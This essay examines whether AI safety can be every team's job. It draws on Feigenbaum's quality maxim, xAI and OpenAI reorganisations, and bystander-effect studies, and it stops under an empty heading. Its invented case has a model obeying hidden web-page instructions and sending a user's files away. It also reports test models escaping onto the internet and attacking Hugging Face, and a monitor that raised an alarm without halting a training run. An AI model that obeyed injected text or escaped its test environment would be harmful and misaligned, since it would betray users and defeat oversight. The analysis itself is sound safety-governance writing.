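# Diffusion of responsibility when AI safety is every team's job

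## What it means to make safety every team's job

Some leaders of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, believe safety should be every team's job rather than a separate department's. Critics answer that no one carries out a duty when it is shared by everyone. Defenders reply that a separate department lets everyone else ignore safety.

Elon Musk put the leaders' position most briefly when he wrote, in a post about his company xAI, that "everyone's job is safety," as quoted on the news page of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. In this dispute, safety means keeping a model from causing serious harm, whether a user deliberately misuses it or the model acts in ways nobody intended.

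The disagreement is about where safety work belongs in a company. Embedded safety work is the safety work that research, engineering and product teams do while they build the model, such as training it to refuse requests for malware. A separate safety function is a team whose main job is safety and which does not report to the team whose work it examines. The reporting line matters as much as the job description. Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who left xAI in February 2026, had led both research and safety there. Safety staff under a leader with both jobs may be independent of individual researchers, but not of the person in charge of research.

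Most companies combine a dedicated safety team with safety work done by the other teams. A safety team of thirty people cannot read every change that several hundred engineers make, so it writes tests and standards and leaves much of the work to the other teams. Those teams usually want someone else to run the tests that need rare expertise, in biology for instance. The practical question is usually which duties go where, and whether any duty ends up with no one.

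In everyday English, "responsible" covers two different things. Responsibility, strictly, is a duty to do something, and many people can hold it at once, as all the drivers on a road have a duty to drive carefully. Accountability is being the one who must explain the outcome and bear its consequences. Quality Magazine quotes Hyman Rickover, the admiral who built the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, as saying of responsibility, "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished." That is hard to fault as a claim about what people owe, but people may not behave as though it were true. Psychologists use the term diffusion of responsibility for the weakening of each person's sense of duty when others share it. They have studied it most through the bystander effect, the finding that a person is less likely to help or speak up when others could do so.

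### Five duties in one release

Take a company with four engineering teams that is about to release a model. The data team collects and filters the text from which the model learns. The training team produces the model and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. The tools team lets it browse the web and run programs, and the product team builds the app and will switch it on for customers. There is no safety department. The chief executive has told all four teams that safety is their job. (The case is invented, but four is a realistic number: Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart (2)* (2026) has Musk dividing xAI into four areas, for its chatbot, coding, video and a software company run by AI agents.)

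Two weeks before the launch, an engineer on the tools team notices that the model sometimes follows instructions hidden in the text of web pages it opens. In one test, it sent a user's files to an address given on the page. A safe release requires five duties: noticing the hazard, doing the safety work, checking that work, deciding whether to proceed, and answering for the result.

Noticing problems works well as a general duty. The engineer saw this one because she works on browsing every day, and a reviewer in another building might have missed it. But telling people to watch for problems is not enough. In *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, Deming (1971) accepted that quality may be everybody's job in a company, but argued that nobody can take part effectively "without rules for action". He meant statistical rules that let people of all ranks know when stepping in would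 help. The engineer would benefit from such a rule, because nobody has told her how many failures are too many. She has seen three bad runs in two hundred. If that rate holds, a model that opens a million such pages will obey about fifteen thousand of them, but someone with a deadline could also take three failures for noise.

Any of the four teams could also do the safety work. The data team could supply examples of pages with hidden instructions, and the training team could use them to teach the model to ignore such text. The tools team could make the model ask before it sends a file anywhere. The product team could launch with browsing turned off. Each fix would take the team a week or require it to give up a feature, and any one fix might make the others unnecessary. Economists call this a volunteer's dilemma, a game in which one person's sacrifice benefits everyone, so each person hopes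 someone else will make it. The work is "everyone's job" in the sense that every team ought to be willing to do it, but that doesn't settle which team will start.

If the training team does start and retrains the model, it will test its own fix, probably on the kinds of page it had in mind when it made the fix. A real check has to come from someone who did not do the work, and no one at this company has that task. The gap is easy to overlook because the training team can assume that the product team tests everything before launch, while the product team can assume that the training team would not hand over an untested model. When people take less care because they expect someone else to catch their errors, it is called reliance on the checker, and here it happens even though there is no checker.

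Several teams cannot each decide separately whether to launch a model, because there is only one decision to make. If no specific person or team is responsible for making it, the launch usually goes ahead, since the date is already set and only a delay requires somebody to act.

Suppose a model leaks the files of several thousand customers, and someone has to answer for it. The data team says it was never responsible for filtering the web pages the model reads while in use. The training team did retrain the model. An engineer on the tools team reported the problem in a chat channel with four hundred members, and the product team shipped on the agreed date. These accounts are all true, and together they illustrate what political theorists call the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for harm when many people each contributed a little to it.

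So the chief executive's rule can be sound for noticing and doing while leaving nobody responsible for checking, deciding and answering. Because she runs the company, the press and the courts may well treat her afterwards as the person who decided and must answer, but she never heard about the three bad runs and so decided nothing about them. The company lacks a named owner, one identified person who holds a given duty and has the authority to carry it out. Someone who takes the blame for a launch she had no power to stop is not its owner, because she lacked that authority.

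### Feigenbaum's maxim and his remedy

Manufacturers had this argument about quality long before AI companies had it about safety. Armand Feigenbaum, an engineer at General Electric, set out an approach he called total quality control in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1956 and developed it in a later book of the same name. He argued that product development, marketing and shipping were just as responsible for quality as the quality engineer.

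He was reacting against a system of specialists. *Total Quality Management*, a study that Prowse, a US Air Force officer, wrote around 1990, traces how factories replaced the craftsman's own care with central inspection, and how quality departments then grew larger and more remote from the shop floor. Inspectors found defects, but no one acted to correct or prevent them. Today's defenders of embedded safety work fear that a safety department would have similar problems.

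Yet Feigenbaum also saw a danger in shared responsibility. Quality Magazine gives his maxim as "Because quality is everybody's job, it may become nobody's job!" This wording comes from a 2020 retelling, so it may not exactly match his own text of the 1950s. The magazine complains that people repeat the first half and drop the warning, when his purpose was to establish accountability. Prowse attributes the first half's popularity to managers, who were willing to accept that quality was everyone's job because it let them go on believing it was "everyone else's job".

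To illustrate the maxim, Quality Magazine describes an old photograph from *Life* of three baseball players looking down at a ball on the grass. All three had gone after it and none had caught it. Diffusion of responsibility is a loss of effort, but shared duties can also fail when everyone is trying, as these players were, if nobody knows whose job it is. Urging people to try harder might fix the loss of effort, but it would not fix the confusion over who should act.

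Feigenbaum's remedy kept everyone responsible for quality but added specialists and named who was responsible for what. Prowse lists Feigenbaum's thirteen requirements for a total quality system, several of which bear directly on the five duties. Management must write down a quality policy and document every person's role in the company. As Prowse summarizes it, good intentions will not go far in a company without quality experts. Regular audits must test whether the whole system works. Assignments must also be clear, and a good way to make them clear is a chart with the areas of responsibility down the side and the responsible function or person across the top. For the company with four teams, the chart would have a tick under every team beside noticing and doing, and no ticks beside the other three duties.

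Feigenbaum also did not think that managers could delegate quality and stop being responsible for it. In IndustryWeek's *Dr. Armand Feigenbaum on Managing for Quality (Part 1)* (1994), an interview, he said that total quality control puts everyone in the organisation to work on quality. He also described companies where separate groups each improve their own area, do not talk to one another and then get stuck. He called that an "abdication of management", because managers were passing their responsibilities to the people below them.

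There is some evidence, though not strong, that the combination works. Prowse reports that Martin Marietta, which built the Pershing missile for the US Army, cut defects by 54 percent over two years in a third of its Orlando operation after it asked workers to pledge defect-free work. The figure had to satisfy Army auditors, but there was no comparison group, and the programme also included clear standards, checks on whether people met them, and rewards. Hughes Aircraft made quality the responsibility of every division in 1984, also with success by Prowse's account. It did so only after the government had refused to accept its Phoenix missiles and Hughes's managers had halted all assembly, so outside checks and managers' power to stop production preceded the general duty.

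The comparison with AI also has a limit. Bad quality costs a manufacturer money in scrap, repairs and warranty claims, and Feigenbaum wanted companies to count those costs. A person harmed by an AI model may not be a customer, and may never learn that a model was involved. The harms that most worry frontier labs have few or no precedents, so there is little to count. A lab could therefore take much longer to notice a vague assignment of duties that a manufacturer would discover within a quarter.

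### The two arguments, premise by premise

The critics' argument runs as follows.

1. A company that says only that safety is every team's job has named no owner for any of the five duties. (True by definition, given the word "only".)
2. People do less about a duty when they know that others hold it too. (Empirical.)
3. The larger number of people does not make up for what each of them leaves undone. (Empirical.)
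4. Deciding and answering require a particular person or body, and a crowd of separate teams cannot do either. (Conceptual.)
5. Therefore such a company will let through hazards that named owners would have stopped.

The defenders argue like this.

1. Hazards enter a model through ordinary engineering choices, and the people who make those choices are best placed to see and remove them. (Empirical.)
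2. Those people take less care when a separate safety department exists, because they expect it to catch their errors. (Empirical.)
3. The department does not catch enough to make up for the care that the teams stop taking. (Empirical.)
4. A company should choose the arrangement that lets the fewest hazards through. (A value judgement, and one that neither side disputes.)
5. Therefore a company should make safety every team's job and do without a separate department.

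Much of the critics' case depends on their claim that numbers do not make up for lost effort. Suppose a named owner would report a given hazard with probability 0.9, and that without an owner each of four teams would report it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one team reports it is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴, which is 0.94 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.87 at *p* = 0.4. The four teams match the owner at about *p* = 0.44, so each team could be about half as likely as the owner to report the hazard before the company was any worse off. Diffusion of responsibility therefore does damage here only if it is severe or if the teams stay silent for a common reason, such as a launch date that all of them want to meet. In that case their chances of reporting are no longer independent, and four teams may be little better than one. The calculation does not apply to deciding what to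 do about a hazard, because four half-hearted decisions do not add up to a firm one.

The defenders also face a difficulty, because they and the critics rely on much the same idea, that people do less when they expect someone else to act. If a safety department makes engineers careless because they expect it to catch their mistakes, the three other engineering teams could have the same effect. A defender would need some reason to think that engineers rely on a department but not on each other. Critics face a similar difficulty, since a named owner gives everyone else one more person to rely on.

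The critics' and defenders' conclusions conflict less than their slogans suggest. A company could accept both the critics' argument that a general duty needs owners and the defenders' argument that a department shouldn't replace everyone else's care. It could then keep both a general duty and a specialised function, which is roughly what Feigenbaum recommended.

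## What leaders of frontier labs have said and how they have reorganised

Elon Musk rejected that combination in February 2026. Two co-founders had just left xAI, and The Verge had interviewed former employees about conditions there. One of them called safety a "dead org at xAI", as Futurism reported in *Safety Last*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, posted some of the quotes on X, and Musk replied.

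### Musk's reply about xAI

In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduced in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Musk wrote that safety was everyone's job and "not some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla and SpaceX make the safest car and the safest rocket without having safety teams, and that NASA trusts SpaceX's Dragon capsule more than any other to fly astronauts.

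The former employees also made more specific complaints than "dead org". One said that xAI hardly reviewed its models any more, apart from running basic filters for things like child sexual abuse material. Another said that engineers sent changes straight to the live product, and that for a long time no human reviewed them. Both spoke anonymously, and unhappy former employees may give a one-sided account. But the organisation chart Musk posted on X had no safety team, and in his reply he defended the lack of a safety department rather than denying it. He did not name anyone who checks xAI's models before release.

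xAI had few safety staff even before the departures. In an article carried on the advocacy group Encode's site, WIRED repeated a Washington Post figure of "two or three" people working on safety at the company in January 2026.

Musk is right that a department with no power is of little use. If it cannot delay a launch or have a model retrained, it exists mostly for outsiders to see, and it is not the named owner of anything. But a company can also fix this by giving the department power. Mowshowitz wondered whether Musk was admitting that xAI's own safety team had been fake, though he wrote that its few members had done all of the company's public-facing safety work.

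Mowshowitz agreed with Musk that safety needs to be everyone's job. He pointed out that the same is true of security, recruiting, quality and cost control, and that companies still have specialists in them. He accepted that safety specialists need not form a department, but wanted to know whether xAI had given the task to any individual.

A general duty to notice hazards also depends on employees being able to report them safely. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued, claiming the company had fired him illegally after he raised safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). This is one man's allegation, and even if true, it does not show how xAI treats everyone who speaks up. But engineers who believed it would have a reason to keep quiet, even if Musk told them that safety was their job.

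Musk's arrangement is too recent to judge by its results. In March 2026, a month after his reply, he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, as Bloomberg reported in *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, later agreed to form a safety team.

### Whether Tesla and SpaceX support his case

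Musk's examples don't seem to help his argument, because the two companies appear to have safety staff and outsiders appear to check them more than they check an AI lab.

Mowshowitz called Musk's claim about safety teams false. He wrote that Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team and that SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance, but he did not cite company documents. The Tesla example is weaker than it sounds, because such teams usually protect factory workers and the land around a plant, and Musk was talking about how safe the cars are. The SpaceX teams are more relevant because their work concerns the rocket. SpaceX has also had a vice president for build and flight reliability, William Gerstenmaier, who used to run human spaceflight at NASA.

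Tesla has assigned one safety duty to particular people in the product that most resembles a frontier lab's. When it launched its driverless taxi service in Austin in 2025, it put a human safety monitor in each car to watch the software, even though its engineers may all have felt responsible for it. Hetzner (2025), in *‘Elon is gambling’*, described a near-deadly incident in which a car drove towards an oncoming train, and quoted the host of a site that tracks Tesla's self-driving software, who argued that the cars were nowhere near safe enough to run without the monitors.

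Whether Tesla makes the safest car is harder to settle. Mowshowitz asked four chatbots, and three chose Mazda and one chose Volvo. He concluded that Tesla's record was fine but not the best. The chatbots' answers are weak evidence, and even a perfect record would not show that the lack of a safety team caused it.

The difference in outside checks matters more. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for American cars, investigates defects and can order recalls. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses commercial rocket launches, and NASA reviewed Dragon for years before certifying it to carry astronauts. So when Musk cites NASA's trust in Dragon, he is citing a separate agency that checked SpaceX's work and could have refused to fly on it. When he wrote his reply, no American agency had to approve new versions of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

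Regulators can also lose their independence. In *Calculating Risk*, published in April 2025, the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations tried to estimate how much legal liability Musk's companies might escape because of his role in the Trump administration. The report is partisan, but the concern behind it applies to any company that relies on outside agencies to check its work.

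In July 2026, Musk himself proposed that leading labs review one another's most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. A rival lab would be about as separate from xAI's engineers as a reviewer could be. The proposal is consistent with his dislike of internal safety departments, but it implies that a model's builders should not be the only ones to examine it.

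### OpenAI's changes from 2024 to July 2026

Unlike Musk, OpenAI's leaders have kept people whose main job is safety, but they have repeatedly moved them between teams and changed whom they report to.

OpenAI started its Superalignment team in 2023 to study how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and Goldman and Kahn (2024) covered his departure in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was on the team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the company was splitting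 it up and merging it into other teams.

The researchers could continue their safety work inside other teams. The promise of 20 percent of computing power was harder to carry over, because OpenAI had made it to a team. Once the members are spread across the company, each has to ask a manager with other priorities for a share, and nobody can demand the full 20 percent.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Mission Alignment had about seven members and largely promoted the company's mission to staff and the public. Although The Next Web describes it as the successor to Superalignment, closing it removed much less safety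 work than closing Superalignment had.

The July 2026 change affected far more people. Johannes Heidecke, who had run OpenAI's safety systems for two years, was leaving. His work had covered training models to behave as intended and testing them for dangerous capabilities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain temporarily took over Heidecke's job.

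Chen gave his reasons in a statement to WIRED, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. He wanted safety work to be part of the development of frontier models, with "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". This puts the defenders' first premise into practice. Safety staff who see a model only in the last two weeks can ask for a delay or a filter, but it is too late for them to change the training data.

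Chen's argument supports bringing safety staff in earlier, but it does not show that they should also report to a research leader. Safety staff could join a project on its first day and still report elsewhere, just as an accountant can while reporting to the finance director. Critics summarised by The Next Web worry that a safety team that reports inside research has less power to delay or block a product than one that reports elsewhere.

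Glaese's job covers both research and safety, as Jimmy Ba's did at xAI. This might do no harm if the executive cares a great deal about safety, but they would be answerable for both and would have to settle alone any conflict between a research deadline and a safety test.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain the danger. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial.

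"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told the site. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two accounts agree, as The Next Web noted, that subject leaders are in charge of the separate risks. They differ over whether the people concerned still form a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since OpenAI hired him from Anthropic in February, moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI. OpenAI's statement did not mention anyone below Jain who leads the team, if it still exists.

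A split by subject gives each risk an owner who understands it. A biologist can judge better than a generalist whether a model's advice would help someone grow a dangerous virus. But this arrangement can miss risks that cross subjects. Suppose a model is slightly below the worrying level in both cybersecurity and self-improvement. Each leader could correctly report that the model has passed, while nobody considers what it could do with both abilities together. The Next Web complained that no single team now "holds the whole picture". OpenAI's answer is presumably that Jain does, which would make her the named owner of the overall assessment, provided she has the time and staff to make one.

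The Next Web also gave reasons for the change. A central risk team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, and its members may know less about a model than the engineers who built it. Many security departments have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason. OpenAI gave a more commercial explanation, calling the change streamlining. At the time, it was preparing to go public, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was telling staff to give up "side quests".

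### Who slowed the model in August

In early August 2026, days after the reported split, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber capabilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. This is some of the best evidence that OpenAI could still stop work under the new arrangement.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys the labs' safety practices, that any model at the "Critical" level, or forecast to reach it, would need additional safeguards during development, whether or not customers would ever use it. OpenAI had no such model at the time. Such a threshold is what Deming meant by a rule for action. Someone who measures a dangerous capability does not have to persuade colleagues from scratch that it matters, because the company agreed on that before it had a launch date to meet.

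A threshold still needs somebody to run the test and somebody to act on the result, and OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. It may have been Jain, Glaese, Altman or a committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company has a dependable procedure or one determined person happened to prevail. The timing also limits what the decision shows about the split. Whatever happened to the Preparedness team in late July, its staff were still at the company in early August, with the tests and habits they had built under the old structure. If the split does weaken the checks, the effect would probably take longer than a week or two to appear.

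In another stop about two months later, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model called Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. This counts against the prediction that a company will ship on the planned date once its safety staff work under research, but it doesn't show how many problems the tests missed.

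### David Robinson's criticism

In the same week, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained in *The Atlantic* why he had resigned. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

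Robinson described his former colleagues as clever, hard-working people who try to make good choices. But he wrote that the company sprints from one launch to the next and "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". OpenAI relies on what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge. Robinson argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the models do. He also acknowledged that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026).

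One of his examples, reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, bears directly on the division of duties. In his account, a training run went wrong after OpenAI had already tightened its security once that summer. The monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the run by hand. Nobody may have known who was allowed to stop it, but the person in charge may equally have been asleep or spent two hours working out whether the alarm was false. These explanations call for different remedies, and only the first involves confusion over responsibility.

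Robinson also wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. After three and a half years, he was among the longest-serving employees. Frequent reorganisations are harder to manage in such a young company because few people remember why an earlier team introduced a particular check.

He wants AI companies to work like nuclear plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He also wants new research on how to make models choose safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much stronger models. He doubts that companies will do this unprompted, so he looks to government regulation. Moving safety staff into or out of research would not by itself meet any of these demands.

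Robinson was well placed to see how OpenAI prepared its launches, but not every part of the engineering. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), Josh Marshall wrote that Robinson led the team that explained the models and their risks to outsiders, and was not a programmer or data scientist. Marshall found him more credible because he had joined in 2023 as a sceptic about catastrophic risk and changed his mind while working there.

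OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can "safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It was also tightening security in its research and testing systems, improving its live monitoring and working more with outside testers. The August slowdown and the shelved launch support the claim about pausing. But a company can stop at each serious alarm and still move too fast in between to prevent the next one, so the pauses do not resolve Robinson's complaint about pace.

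### Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has a central Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews teams' work. Google DeepMind (2025) said the council works across teams to monitor new risks, review ethics and safety assessments and put protections in place. Outside firms, including Apollo Research, also tested the company's Gemini 3 model. Google (2026) called its wider approach "multi-layered", combining human expertise, user feedback and automated systems from development until after launch. These are the companies' own descriptions, and they do not show how often the council has rejected an assessment.

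Anthropic has teams whose main job is safety. Mrinank Sharma, who headed one of them, Safeguards Research, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a letter, quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Sharma did not give a specific reason for leaving, so his letter cannot be read as a complaint about where Anthropic places responsibility for safety, but it does suggest that even the head of a dedicated safety team may find it hard to act on good intentions.

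Meta made a change like OpenAI's much earlier. In November 2023 it disbanded its Responsible AI team but kept the members, as OpenAI later did with Superalignment. Most moved to the group building generative AI products, and the others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

In early 2023, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, but kept the Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that May that nearly 350 people at the company worked on responsible AI, a little over a third of them full time and the rest as part of another job. That resembles Feigenbaum's arrangement more than Musk's, although we can't tell from the headcount whether any of the 350 could stop a product.

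### Which duties have a known holder

All of these companies expect their staff in general to notice hazards. The holders of the work, the checks and the decision vary more.

| Company | Safety work and checking | Deciding whether to proceed |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | No safety team on the February 2026 organisation chart | Musk, by former employees' accounts |
| OpenAI | Research leaders for three areas of risk, under Saachi Jain | A board committee has final approval, but OpenAI has not said who ordered the August slowdown |
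| Google DeepMind | The teams write assessments and the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews them | Committees listed in its safety framework |
| Anthropic | Dedicated safety teams, including Safeguards Research | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Meta | Staff in product and infrastructure teams, after the 2023 change | Senior leaders |
| Microsoft | Product teams, under rules from the Office of Responsible AI | Senior executives |

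OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee shows why assigning responsibility for safety to a named body may not be enough. 华尔街见闻 describes the committee as having final approval over safety decisions, which lets it refuse a launch that somebody brings to it. Stopping a training run in the middle of the night requires a different power, which a committee cannot use quickly.

No company in the table has said publicly which person would answer for a serious failure. Outsiders address their demands to the company as a whole. House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped control, and 42 state attorneys general began investigating OpenAI with a subpoena about its advertising, user data and internal policies. Investors might bear the cost of a failure at xAI. Two former OpenAI employees and a group of non-profits warned investors in a letter that xAI's safety record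 was an "unpriced risk" for anyone buying SpaceX shares.

### Whether any reorganisation caused an incident

None of these cases shows that a reorganisation caused an incident, and in several of them the incident came first. Grok praised Hitler in the summer of 2025 and produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent late that year, as Nolan recounted. Ba, who led safety at xAI, left in February 2026, after both incidents.

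One of The Verge's anonymous sources partly blamed Grok's turn to sexual content on the company letting its safety team go. He may have meant earlier dismissals, which would have come before the change in content. But another former employee said that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as censorship. If so, that view could explain both the loss of the safety staff and the content, and a larger safety team might have changed little.

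OpenAI's most serious incident began before the July changes. Models the company was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models that developers share. The Next Web reported that the breakout went on for months before anyone caught it. OpenAI had closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams long before, but there is no evidence that either would have been watching the test environment. The training run that someone stopped by hand came later, possibly after the reorganisation. Robinson attributed failures like that one to the company's speed and its habit of fixing problems after release, and he did not blame the new reporting lines.

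Robinson noted that Anthropic, which had no comparable upheaval, accidentally switched off its own safeguards through a configuration error. Counting incidents at each lab would not settle which arrangement is safer, because a lab that looked less carefully or disclosed less would appear to have a better record. Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face breakout comes from OpenAI's own disclosure at Black Hat, a security conference.

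## Why people act less when others share the duty

The labs' records cannot show whether people neglect a duty because they share it, since each company changed many other things at once. Psychologists have tested this more directly by staging emergencies and varying how many people know about them. Their results support the critics' claim that each person does less when others share the duty, but give much weaker support to the claim that the group as a whole does worse, which is what matters to anyone who needs help.

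### Three reasons for doing nothing

*Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* (Stalder, 2008) describes three processes that can stop a bystander from acting, drawn from a 1981 review by psychologists Latané and Nida.

One reason is diffusion of responsibility itself. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), the paper that started this line of research, explained how it might work. A lone witness knows that any help has to come from her, but when there are several witnesses, each feels only part of that pressure and expects only part of the blame. A witness who can't see the others can also tell herself that somebody is already helping. At the invented company with four teams, an engineer on the training team who heard about the model sending away a user's files might assume that the tools team had already warned whoever was running the launch.

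People also misread one another's calm. Someone who is unsure whether an event is serious looks at how others are reacting. If they all look calm while they make up their minds, each concludes from the others that nothing is wrong, even though nobody is shirking. Engineers in a meeting could all see a chart showing three failures in two hundred runs and say nothing, because each took the others' silence as an expert opinion that the failures weren't serious.

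The remaining process is fear of looking foolish. A person who raises a false alarm does so in front of others, who at work may include the people who decide on promotions.

A company would need different remedies for these causes. Naming an owner counters diffusion of responsibility, because the owner knows that everyone else is relying on her. It does little to stop her from misreading her colleagues' calm, since she can look around the same meeting and decide, like them, that three failures are noise. An agreed threshold for raising an alarm is more useful for that problem. It also makes a false alarm less embarrassing, because the engineer who raises it is only applying a rule.

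### The seizure experiment

The psychologists Darley and Latané began from the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 people had watched from their apartments and done nothing. Later researchers questioned that account, and at least one neighbour apparently shouted at the attacker, but the reports led Darley and Latané to suspect that the witnesses had held back because each knew that others were watching.

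To test this, they put each participant, a New York University student, alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone. The student expected to discuss the problems of college life with other students over an intercom, but all the other voices were recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter promised not to listen. One recording was of a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he started to stammer, asked for help, choked and said he was going to die. The recording cut out after about two minutes. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and find someone, and stopped the experiment after six minutes.

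Some students believed that only they could hear the man, while others believed that one or four more people were listening. Nobody could see or hear how the others were reacting, so the result could not be affected by students mistaking other people's calm for a sign that nothing was wrong.

| People who could help | Participants | Reported before the fit ended | Time to report (seconds) | Chance that at least one person in such a group reports |
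|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 | 84% |

Every student who thought no one else could hear the victim eventually reported the fit, compared with 62 percent of those who thought four others were listening. No one who was still in the room three minutes after the fit went on to report it before the experiment ended.

The students who stayed put were still concerned about the man. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they asked the experimenter whether he was being looked after. Darley and Latané thought these students were still torn over whether to help when time ran out. Personality tests, including one for a sense of social responsibility, did not predict who would act. If that holds elsewhere, a company can't solve the problem just by hiring conscientious people.

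The students also said that the presence of others had not affected their behavior, although the figures show that it had. If a frontier lab asked its engineers whether they left safety to their colleagues, they might also sincerely say no and be mistaken.

### One person's chance and the group's

The famous fall from 85 to 31 percent is in the chance that any one bystander acts, but a victim needs only one person to act. If each of five bystanders acts with probability 0.31, independently of the others, the chance that none of them does is 0.69⁵, or about 16 percent. Someone therefore acts about 84 percent of the time, almost as often as a lone bystander does. Stalder complains that some articles and textbooks nevertheless define the bystander effect as a victim's lower chance of getting help.

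Darley and Latané made this calculation themselves and gave the formula in a footnote. They concluded that after the first minute the victim had a high chance of getting help from a group of any size.

The figures are imprecise because only 13 students were in the condition with five possible helpers. Four of them reported before the fit ended, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 58 percent. The chance that at least one of five people would report could then be anywhere from about 50 to 99 percent. Five people might do as well as one, but the experiment is too small to confirm it.

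People who share a duty also take longer to act when they do act. In one experiment, students heard someone having a fit. After 45 seconds, about half of those who thought they were the only listener had gone for help, but none of those who believed four others were listening had. This delay may not matter for a flaw that an engineer finds two months before a launch, but it could matter a great deal when a training run goes wrong at night.

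The assumption of independence is reasonable for strangers in separate rooms, but less so for teams that share a deadline. Suppose that half the time the deadline keeps all five people quiet, and that the rest of the time each speaks up with probability 0.62. Each person still speaks up 31 percent of the time overall, so a study that measured only individuals would show no difference. But the chance that at least one person speaks up falls from 84 percent to about 50 percent, or 0.5 × (1 − 0.38⁵).

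Some evidence suggests that contact between bystanders makes it less likely that anyone will help. Stalder re-examined the experiments that Latané and Nida had reviewed and corrected a small error in one of their averages. When bystanders knew of one another but could not communicate, the chance that someone in a group would help averaged 89 percent, compared with 82 percent for people on their own. When real groups could see each other, they no longer had this advantage. People on their own helped in 61 percent of cases, while at least one person helped in 51 percent of pairs, 49 percent of groups of three and 58 percent of groups of five.

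Stalder suggested that diffusion of responsibility alone may be too weak to leave a victim without help, and that the other two processes, which work best when people can watch each other, may also be needed. He warned that the two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways as well. The 89 percent is also an estimate, because those experiments put one real person among imaginary companions and the reviewers then applied the same formula, which assumes that people act independently. But two studies of requests sent over the internet used real groups and had similar results. As the number of recipients grew, each was less likely to answer, yet the sender was more likely to hear from somebody.

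Engineers in the same launch meeting are more like the groups whose members could see each other. A company with several hundred engineers can't assume that having so many people will make up for what each one leaves undone.

### Obvious and ambiguous danger

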